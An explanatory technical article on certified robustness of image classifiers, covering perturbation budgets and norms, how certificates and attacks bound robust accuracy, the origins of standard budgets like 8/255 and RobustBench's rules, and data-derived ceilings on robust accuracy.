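# Certified robustness at large perturbation sizes, and how to choose the size used in evaluation

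## What a perturbation budget is and what a certificate says about it

An image classifier takes a picture's colour values and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make it return a wrong label by changing those values, even when the change is too small to see. Some classifiers come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the label stays the same under every change up to a stated size. That size is the perturbation budget, written ε.

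Fewer images can be certified as the budget grows. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, once for a budget of 2/255 and once for 8/255. The first version labelled 79.21% of unaltered images correctly, and they could certify 65.08%. For the second version, the figures were 53.69% and 35.84%. Anyone reporting this classifier's robustness has to choose a budget, and that choice can nearly halve the result.

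A robustness claim needs to state a perturbation size. An attacker with no limit could paint over a cat until the picture showed a dog, and then "dog" would be the right answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for every defence to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The budget is the part of the threat model that limits how much the attacker may change the input.

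### Measuring the size of a change

Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 on that scale, or eight brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a change to the picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. A norm is a rule for calculating the size of the change from that list.

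Two norms dominate this field. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the attacker may move all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps and none by nine. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

where δ is the change and d is the number of values. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker can concentrate the change or spread it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale: an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. If a picture had only two values, the inputs within an ℓ∞ budget would fill a square around it, and those within an ℓ2 budget a disc.

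### What a proof looks like

A classifier with two inputs is enough to illustrate a certificate. Suppose it computes s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when s is negative. The input (0.4, 0.7) gives s = 1, so the answer is "cat". The two answers are separated by the line s = 0, and the input's ℓ2 distance from that line is s divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is 1/5, or 0.2. No change with ℓ2 length below 0.2 can alter the answer, and this guarantee is a complete certificate. In ℓ∞, the attacker does best to lower both inputs equally, and s reaches zero once each has dropped by 1/7, about 0.143. The same classifier and input give a different radius in each norm, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

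Neural networks have boundaries with many bends, which make the same calculation a hard search. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), formulates it as a minimisation. For each wrong label, the minimisation finds the smallest value of the true label's score minus the wrong label's score among inputs within the budget. If this value is above zero for every wrong label, the original input is certified.

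Complete verification finds the smallest lead exactly. When a complete verifier returns "not verified", an input that changes the label exists. The computation it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues estimate that it is practical for networks of up to around 100,000 neurons, and only if their training made them easy to verify. Incomplete verification instead computes a lower bound on the lead. It is much faster, but its "not verified" is ambiguous, since the input may be fragile or the bound may be too loose. One well-studied family of bounds, based on linear programming, is loose enough that it usually certifies budgets 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

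Certificates also differ in reliability. A deterministic certificate is always correct, barring a bug or a rounding error, while a probabilistic certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier that takes the majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Its certificates are probabilistic because it estimates the vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of error at 0.1% per image, which allows for about ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. That is too few to matter for a percentage computed over the whole test set, but the chance of error may matter to a user who cares about one particular input.

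### Attacks overestimate robustness and certificates underestimate it

Most evaluations of robustness use attacks, which are programs that search the inputs within the budget for one that changes the label. A successful search proves that the picture is not robust at that budget, but a failed search may have missed a harmful change. Attack-tested accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attacks tried, is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a better attack brings it down closer to the true value. Researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, for this purpose.

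A count of certificates instead underestimates robust accuracy, because it leaves out every robust picture that the verifier could not prove robust. True robust accuracy on a test set lies between the two figures. Zhang and Sun (2024) build on this point in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*.

For the network trained by Melis and colleagues, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under AutoAttack. At 2/255, accuracy under attack was 68.39% and certified accuracy was 65.08%. At 8/255, they were 36.69% and 35.84%. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so at 8/255 the verifier understates it by at most 0.85 percentage points and is not the reason the score is low.

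The gap is often much wider. Melis and colleagues started from a "teacher" network of the same design, which they had trained only to withstand attacks. At 2/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.41%, higher than the certified network's, but its certified accuracy was about zero. That zero is weak evidence of fragility, because it means that the verifier settled none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Li and colleagues note that complete verification has found high robustness in networks trained this way that are small enough for it. The two figures establish only that the teacher's true robust accuracy is at most 72.41%.

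### From certified radii to an accuracy curve

An input's certified radius is the largest budget at which its prediction is provably constant, so it is found for each input rather than fixed in advance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as a common way to present certificates. The two-input example above has a certified radius of 0.2 in ℓ2. The radius depends on the input, the classifier and the method of proof, and a better method can raise it without any change to the classifier.

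Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. In an invented example with five pictures, the classifier correctly labels a cat (certified ℓ2 radius 0.2), a ship (0.4), a frog (0.7) and a truck (1.1), but mistakes a dog for a cat (0.9).

| Budget ε | Pictures that count | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat, ship, frog, truck | 80% |
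| 0.25 | ship, frog, truck | 60% |
| 0.5 | frog, truck | 40% |
| 0.75 | truck | 20% |
| 1.0 | truck | 20% |
| 1.25 | none | 0% |

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The prediction for the dog is wrong, so it never counts toward certified accuracy, even though it has a certificate.

The accuracy curve plots the right-hand column against the budget. It can stay level, as it does between 0.75 and 1.0, but it can never rise. Every change within a small budget is also within a larger one, so a proof for the larger budget covers the smaller, and a picture that counts at 1.0 also counts at 0.5. This holds for any classifier and any data. Some fall is built into the definition, and the dispute is over why real curves drop so far at budgets where people can barely see the changes.

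In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) published an early example for CIFAR-10. They used extra training data and chose their best classifier at each ℓ2 radius, certifying 81% of images at a radius of 0.25, 63% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 16% at 2.25.

Attacks also yield a curve. For each picture, an attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the curve shows the share of pictures for which that change is larger than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the curves of two models can cross. When they do, which model is more robust depends on the budget.

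### Converting between norms

Salman's figures are in ℓ2 and those of Melis and colleagues are in ℓ∞, so they cannot be compared directly. Converting between the two norms is possible, but the conversion is asymmetric. The largest ℓ2 change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves each of the d values by the full ε, so its length is √(d × ε²) = ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least ε√d to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget.

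For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has radius 1.74. For a budget of 2/255, the radius is 0.43. ImageNet photographs are normally 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, so √d is about 388 and a budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results stop well short of that radius, with 12% of images certified at 3.0.

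A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of only up to 2.3 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and about a third of a step on ImageNet.

A certificate converted from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is valid, but it also covers changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, for example, includes changing one value from 0 to 1. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) therefore treats the converted figure as a lower bound on ℓ∞ robustness. Salman and colleagues certified 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which implies at least 25% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Two years later, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reported 40.06% at that budget with a network designed for ℓ∞. A better conversion probably could not make smoothing competitive in ℓ∞, because *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness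 for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is already close to the best that smoothing can do for an arbitrary classifier.

### Large compared with what

Is 8/255 a large budget? That depends on the yardstick, and researchers use at least three.

This budget is small compared with the distance between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞. If the budget is below half that distance, about 27/255, no altered picture can be within reach of two training pictures from different classes, so the training pictures don't rule out a classifier that is robust on all of them. The measurement covers only pictures in the dataset, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rarer, closer pairs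 may exist outside it.

The same 8/255 is large for certification methods. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest share of CIFAR-10 images that any method certified was 40.39% at 8/255, compared with 65.08% at 2/255.

The last standard for a budget is how inputs change where the system is used. A budget that matches those changes is the deployment budget, and it may be very different from 8/255. A sticker on a road sign changes the pixels in a small patch by far more than 8/255 and leaves the rest unchanged. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, whose author can rewrite as much of the program as he likes provided it still does its damage, so limiting the size of the change may serve no purpose.

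Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about which budget to use. Some keep to a few fixed budgets so that results stay comparable, as the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) does with 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Others judge budgets against the limits of the data. Zhang and Sun use the overlap between classes to derive an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier, and Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, uses information theory to derive a limit for robot-control models. People who work on better certificates attribute much of the fall in certified accuracy at larger budgets to defects in current methods. They can point to Salman and colleagues, who raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 from 22% to 38% by changing the training without changing the method of proof. A fourth group would set the budget according to the conditions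 of use. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no concrete security scenario that requires the usual small budgets, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes that robustness assessments under the EU AI Act start from a list of the perturbations to expect in each domain.

These positions partly reflect different purposes, which can reasonably call for different budgets. But they also depend on factual questions about why certified accuracy falls so steeply and whether a result at one budget is evidence about results at another.

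## The case for a few fixed budgets that everyone uses

Keeping to a few standard budgets lets researchers compare methods at the same budget, even if they don't know why certified accuracy falls at larger ones. This is the main argument for standard budgets. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) certified 63.59% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 29.05% at 8/255. In the comparison that Melis and colleagues published eight years later, the best figures were 65.08% and 40.39%. Because the budgets are the same, readers can tell that certified accuracy has improved considerably at 8/255 but hardly at all at 2/255, where accuracy on unaltered pictures rose instead, from 64.07% to 79.21%.

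A fixed norm and budget also make the rules exact. Testing a classifier on altered pictures requires the right label for each one. When the budget is too small to change what a picture shows, every altered picture keeps the original's label, so a program can score any number of them without a human judge. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* mostly criticizes the standard budgets but grants that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. Certification requires such rules, because a proof must cover a mathematically defined set of inputs, and "every picture that still looks like a cat" has no mathematical definition.

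Failure at a small budget is also conclusive. *RobustBench* lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures but 0.00% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so testing it at a larger ℓ∞ budget would add nothing. This reasoning applies only when an attack has succeeded, because a missing certificate does not prove that a successful attack exists.

### Where the standard values came from

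The benefits of sharing a budget don't determine what size it should be. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures that an attack had altered, a method known as adversarial training. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and one almost ten times as large, 0.3, for MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they gave no reason for either number. They pointed out that an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can defeat any classifier by turning every picture a uniform grey, but many smaller budgets remain possible. A year later, Wong and colleagues described 8/255 as the usual budget in work based on attacks.

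The smaller ℓ∞ values come from early work on certificates. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) certified MNIST classifiers at 0.1 and concluded that much work remained to understand which changes a classifier should resist. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds for CIFAR-10 and plotted them over a range of budgets. Wong and colleagues chose 2/255 for comparison, a budget at which the earlier method had certified only 20% of images.

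They gave no reason for using 0.1 or 2/255, but probably chose these sizes partly because certificates worked much better at them than at larger ones. On MNIST, 3.1% of images lacked a correct, certified label at 0.1, compared with 33.6% at 0.3.

The ℓ2 value of 36/255 has a documented derivation. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 budget comparable to their ℓ∞ budget, so they looked for the radius at which the two sets of permitted changes have about the same volume. They used this approximation:

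ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞

An MNIST picture has 784 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 converts to an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Any two digits in the collection are at least 3.24 apart, about twice that budget. For CIFAR-10, 2/255 was converted to 36/255, or about 0.14. The formula gives that result only if it uses the number of pixels, 1,024. Using all 3,072 colour values gives about 63/255, so the standard value probably comes from a mistake.

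Equal volume doesn't mean equal protection either. The ℓ2 radius that covers the whole ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is 0.43, three times as large.

The remaining two values are 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *RobustBench* adopted both from "the literature" without naming a paper for either. Salman and colleagues had reported certified accuracy at 0.5 in 2019, but only as one point on a curve. RobustBench's maintainers justify all their budgets by saying that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary input within the budget. This explains why a budget shouldn't be too large, but not why it should have a particular value. By Yang and colleagues' measurement, the CIFAR-10 training images would allow ℓ∞ budgets of up to about 27/255.

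An arbitrary value can still serve for comparing methods. It can't tell anyone how much robustness is enough.

### How RobustBench applies the budgets

RobustBench's maintainers created it because, after more than 3,000 papers on the subject, it was still unclear which defences worked. They fix one budget for each combination of dataset and norm and rank models by their accuracy under attack at that budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the benchmark, but calls it widely recognised and says its most commonly reported task is CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

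A shared budget is of little use if people test against attacks of different strength, so *RobustBench* fixes the attack too. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They require a public paper and, for a verified entry, the trained model. They also exclude certain designs:

- classifiers whose gradients are zero, because most attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change;
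- classifiers that behave randomly;
- classifiers that run an optimisation procedure for every prediction.

These designs often make attacks fail without making the model more robust. Even within the rules, AutoAttack can be too weak. One paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its model, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. When the maintainers ran one of AutoAttack's four attacks from 30 starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. The leaderboard shows the lowest figure anyone has found.

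RobustBench does not measure certified accuracy. Its maintainers think attack results are usually much closer to a model's true robustness than certified accuracy is, so they evaluate certified models with attacks, as they do all other models. Their rule against random behaviour also excludes randomized smoothing in its usual form. Researchers who certify at 8/255 or 0.5 are therefore following a convention rather than a leaderboard rule.

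In May 2026, the model collection that accompanies the leaderboard had these entries at the top:

| Dataset | Budget | Models listed | Best accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 76 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 21 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

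The newest of these models date from 2024, but results at 8/255 have still improved since 2017. That year, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tried, and AutoAttack is generally a harder test.

Ranking methods at one budget puts some of them at a disadvantage. MMA training, for example, tries to push the decision boundary as far as possible from each picture instead of aiming at a single budget. It comes last among the defended models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table, with 41.44% robust accuracy. The table reports robustness at only one budget, so it doesn't show whether MMA training would do better at others.

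### Attackers who ignore the budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues object that real attackers are rarely limited to changes of small norm. Under the standard rules, the attacker is given a random image and may alter it slightly. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers will tolerate obvious cropping or a wide border. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

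An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary picture and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Training for robustness often makes this easier, because it raises the error rate on unaltered pictures. The network that Melis and colleagues trained for perturbations of size 8/255 mislabels 46.31% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so an attacker would need about two tries on average to find an error.

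Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken at its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They let an attack change the background of each picture by any amount, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to its internals.

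*RobustBench* replies that robustness to small norm changes is "necessary but not sufficient". On this view, the norm ball is a minimum test, not a model of an attacker. An attacker who can make any change that preserves the content can also make tiny ones, so a classifier that fails at 8/255 also fails against this stronger attacker. The MNIST experiment doesn't refute this, because it shows only that passing the test is not enough, and *RobustBench* agrees that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

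The reply works only for attackers who can make the small changes. It applies to the people streaming the boxing match, who control every pixel of their video. A person with a sticker cannot adjust each value in a car's camera image by up to eight steps, so a failure at 8/255 is weak evidence that the sticker would work. Passing the standard test is therefore not a minimum requirement for resisting that person.

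Researchers could also defend the standard budgets by showing that progress on them carries over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues say this was the original hope. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce the norm-ball test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. By 2018 they judged that solutions to it did not seem to generalise.

Later evidence from RobustBench is mixed. Its CIFAR-10 models that are more accurate under attack also tend to be more accurate on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, but this pattern fails for some kinds of damage. In a small demonstration with heavy fog, *RobustBench* reports 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones.

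### A borrowed budget in medical imaging

Standard budgets also spread to fields they were not chosen for. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether classifiers rely on nonrobust features in five collections of medical images, including CT slices and tissue samples. Nonrobust features are patterns that help to predict the right class, but a tiny change to the image can make them indicate another class. To define "tiny", the paper used a budget of 4/255, citing RobustBench for it as a common choice. RobustBench uses that value for ImageNet, but it uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as the medical images in the study.

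Mouton and colleagues altered each training image within the budget until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Only the patterns changed by the alterations matched the new labels. A new network trained on these images reached 59.24% accuracy on unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. They also trained networks to resist changes of up to 4/255. This lowered accuracy on tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it on damaged versions of the same images from 24.89% to 45.78%.

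They then repeated the training with a budget of 8/255. The robust networks had slightly lower test accuracy than before. The networks trained on switched patterns did a little better on some collections and clearly worse on others, but stayed well above chance. The finding that such patterns are useful on ordinary test images therefore holds for both budgets.

The check at 8/255 covers only accuracy on unaltered images. Mouton and colleagues showed the advantage of robust networks on damaged images only at 4/255, and that advantage matters more for a hospital whose scans differ from the training data. They also trained separate networks for each budget, so we can't tell from their comparison whether a network trained at 4/255 keeps any of its robustness at 8/255. Both budgets come from benchmarks of everyday photographs, not from measurements of how medical images vary in practice. Mouton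 and colleagues expect that a radiologist would see no difference in the altered images, but they report no test of this.

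## The case that the data set a ceiling on robustness

In principle, one can work out, without training a network, how much robustness the data allow, though nobody derived the standard budgets from such a calculation. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are close enough together, no classifier can be robust on both. Enough pairs like this put a ceiling on the robust accuracy of every possible classifier. On this view, a budget is large when its ceiling is well below 100%. If certified accuracy falls because the ceiling falls, neither better training nor better proofs can restore it.

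### Inputs within twice the budget of each other

Suppose the cat and dog pictures are at most 2ε apart. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either one into it. The classifier must give that halfway picture a single label, which will be wrong for at least one of the two, so it can be robustly right on at most one of them. If the two pictures are more than 2ε apart, no picture is within ε of both, and the pair sets no limit on robustness.

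Counting such pairs isn't enough to find the ceiling, because one picture can belong to several. A cat that is close to ten dogs is part of ten pairs but need cost only one error, since a classifier that answers "dog" all around the cat can still be right on the ten dogs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solved this problem for two equally common classes. They proved that the lowest robust error any classifier can have is

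least error = (1 − C) / 2

where C is the optimal transport cost between the two classes. Optimal transport is the theory of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here, moving a picture of one class onto a picture of the other is free if the two are within 2ε of each other and costs 1 otherwise. If the whole of one class can move onto the other for free, C is 0 and the least error is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. If no free move exists, C is 1 and some classifier makes no robust errors at all. The formula is exact, because there is always a classifier that attains the least error.

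For a collection with n pictures in each class, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the distance between every picture of one class and every picture of the other.
2. Mark each pair at a distance of 2ε or less as a conflict.
3. Find the largest set of conflicts in which no picture appears twice, which computer scientists call a maximum matching.

If this set contains M pairs, C is 1 − M/n and the least error is M/(2n). Each pair forces at least one error, and the pairs share no pictures, so there must be at least M errors. M errors are also enough, because the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about graphs, shows that one can always find M pictures such that every conflict involves at least one of them. A classifier that is wrong on those M can be robustly right on all the others.

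In a small example of the method, the inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0, 1 and 2 and class B at 3, 5 and 9.

| Budget ε | Conflict distance 2ε | Conflicts | Largest matching | Least error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–3, 2–3 | 1 pair | 1/6 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0–3, 1–3, 2–3, 2–5 | 2 pairs | 2/6 |
| 3.5 | 7 | all except 0–9 and 1–9 | 3 pairs | 1/2 |

At a budget of 1, both conflicts involve the point 3. A classifier that answers A below 3.5 and B above it gets that point wrong and is robustly right on the other five. At a budget of 1.5, a classifier with its boundary at 3 fails on the points 2 and 3, and no classifier does better. At a budget of 3.5, no classifier does better than always answering A, which gets half the points right. The ceiling drops from 100% to 50% as the budget grows, even though the classes don't overlap and every label is certain.

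*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends the result to attacks that cannot be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels. In this general setting, the formula gives only a lower bound on the error, but it is exact for distance-based attacks when any two inputs have a midpoint, as images do if we ignore the rounding of colour values.

### The ceiling for two bell curves

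The formula gives the ceiling only for the finite set of pictures it is applied to. Finding the ceiling for every input that could occur requires the full distribution of each class. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated that ceiling for Gaussian data, in which each class follows a bell curve.

In the simplest version, the attacker's norm matches the shape of the data. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres each lie two units from the midpoint between them. The strongest attack shifts every input by ε towards the other class, which leaves the centres 2 − ε from the midpoint. The lowest possible error is then Q(2 − ε), where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. This is 2.3% at ε = 0, 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. A boundary at the midpoint is best for every ε, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

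That changes when the norms don't match. Suppose, as an invented example, that the data has 401 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class centres lie 2 from their midpoint in one strong feature and 0.1 from it in each of the 400 weak ones. Without an attacker, the best classifier combines all 401 features and errs on 0.23% of inputs. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can shift every feature by 0.1 at once, which removes the difference between the classes in all 400 weak features and raises that classifier's error to 9.0%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature errs on 2.9% of inputs under attack, the lowest rate possible, but without an attacker it errs on 2.3% rather than 0.23%.

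Here the most accurate classifier differs from the most robust one, and the best classifier depends on the perturbation budget. The weak features are nonrobust, like the patterns that Mouton and colleagues studied in medical images. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute these features to a mismatch between the norm chosen for the attacker and the geometry of the data.

### Ceilings computed from real pictures

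Bhagoji and colleagues applied their algorithm to three data sets, using 2,000 training pictures from each of the classes labelled 3 and 7. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and trainers in Fashion-MNIST (a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues also used adversarial training to train a network on each pair of classes, and each network's error under attack was above the least possible error.

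Training no longer converged beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. They suggest that at such budgets an attack moves a large share of the data close to the boundary. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 poorly. Training failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two data sets, yet by their own calculation CIFAR-10 needs a much larger ℓ2 budget before the ceiling falls to 50%. Something other than the distance between the classes probably stopped the training for CIFAR-10's cats and horses.

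In ℓ∞, the lowest possible error was zero at almost every budget tested. It jumped to 50% at a budget of 0.5, where the uniform-grey attack becomes possible. The standard ℓ∞ budgets are far below 0.5.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from two classes to any number. Checking pairs of pictures for conflicts is then no longer enough, because an attacker may be able to turn three pictures of three different classes into the same picture. Suppose three such pictures are equally common and each conflicts with the other two. If the attacker cannot turn all three into the same picture, a classifier that guesses at random between the two classes wherever two pictures overlap is right half the time on each, so the least possible error is 1/2. If the attacker can, the classifier must split its guesses among three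 labels there, and the least possible error rises to 2/3.

Their general method assigns each picture a number q between 0 and 1, the chance that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. If an attacker can turn a group of pictures from different classes into the same picture, their q values can add up to at most 1. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, then gives the highest possible average q, which is the ceiling on robustness.

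The number of groups soon becomes too large to list, so Dai and colleagues also solved the problem with only the small groups. Leaving out a group can make the ceiling too high but never too low, so the result is still a valid upper bound. The omission also seems to make little difference. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, adding three million groups of three and ten million groups of four did not change the answer. On the full training sets, the least error was zero for MNIST at ℓ2 budgets of 1.52 and 2.0 and for CIFAR-10 at 1.0 and 2.0, although the best certified models for CIFAR-10 failed on about 60% of pictures at 1.0 and about 80% at 2.0.

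These ceilings concern the share of errors, but most networks are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. The loss is zero when the network is fully confident in the right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) proves that the same constraints on q apply to this loss, but the aim is to maximize the average of log q instead of the average of q.

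In the example of points on a line, with a budget of 1, the points 1 and 2 both conflict with 3. A classifier can minimise errors by giving the first two a q of 1 and the point 3 a q of 0, but under cross-entropy that zero would make the loss infinite. The values that minimise cross-entropy are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which give an average loss of 0.32 over all six points. No classifier can achieve a lower average loss under attack, so an engineer can compare 0.32 directly with the loss of a network in training.

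### How far apart the classes are

If every pair of pictures with different labels is more than 2ε apart, there are no conflicts and the ceiling for the collection is 100%. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the two closest training pictures with different labels in CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Collection | Closest pair with different labels (ℓ∞) | Half that distance | Budget Yang and colleagues call typical |
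|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

All four typical budgets are below half the distance, though only narrowly for SVHN. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet depend on some data cleaning. The table leaves out three of SVHN's 73,257 entries, which are two copies of one picture with different labels and another picture that is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. No classifier can be right on both copies of a picture that has two different labels, whatever the budget, but a handful of such duplicates barely lowers the ceiling.

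Yang and colleagues also proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier answers correctly. They show that this classifier can be built from a function that changes only gradually near the data, which is the kind of function that training methods for robustness try to produce.

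The proof assumes that one knows every possible member of each class, not just those in a training set. With training pictures alone, an unfamiliar cat may be closer to a known dog than to any known cat. A perfect classifier may therefore exist even if nobody has enough data to find it. Unlike a ceiling, this limit could be lifted with more pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues analysed a Gaussian model in which the learner has to estimate the class centres from examples. For that model, earlier bounds put the number of examples needed for robustness to an ℓ∞ attacker at roughly ε²d, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the perturbation size and d is the number of features. Doubling ε then takes about four times as much data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise to new pictures.

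### Why a finite collection makes the ceiling too high

The ceilings from matching, linear programs and class separation apply to the pictures in a particular collection. The true ceiling for all pictures of the same kind can be lower, and it is never higher than the average ceiling computed from random samples. The classifier that is best for the whole distribution has, on average, the same robust error on a random sample as on the distribution. The best classifier for that sample does at least as well, and usually better, because it can fit accidents of the sample. The least error computed from a sample is therefore too low on average, and the ceiling too high.

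When the centres of the bell curves are two units from the midpoint, the curves overlap, and every classifier errs on at least 2.3% of inputs even without an attacker. But no two inputs in a finite sample will coincide exactly, so at a budget of zero the matching algorithm finds no conflicts and returns a ceiling of 100%.

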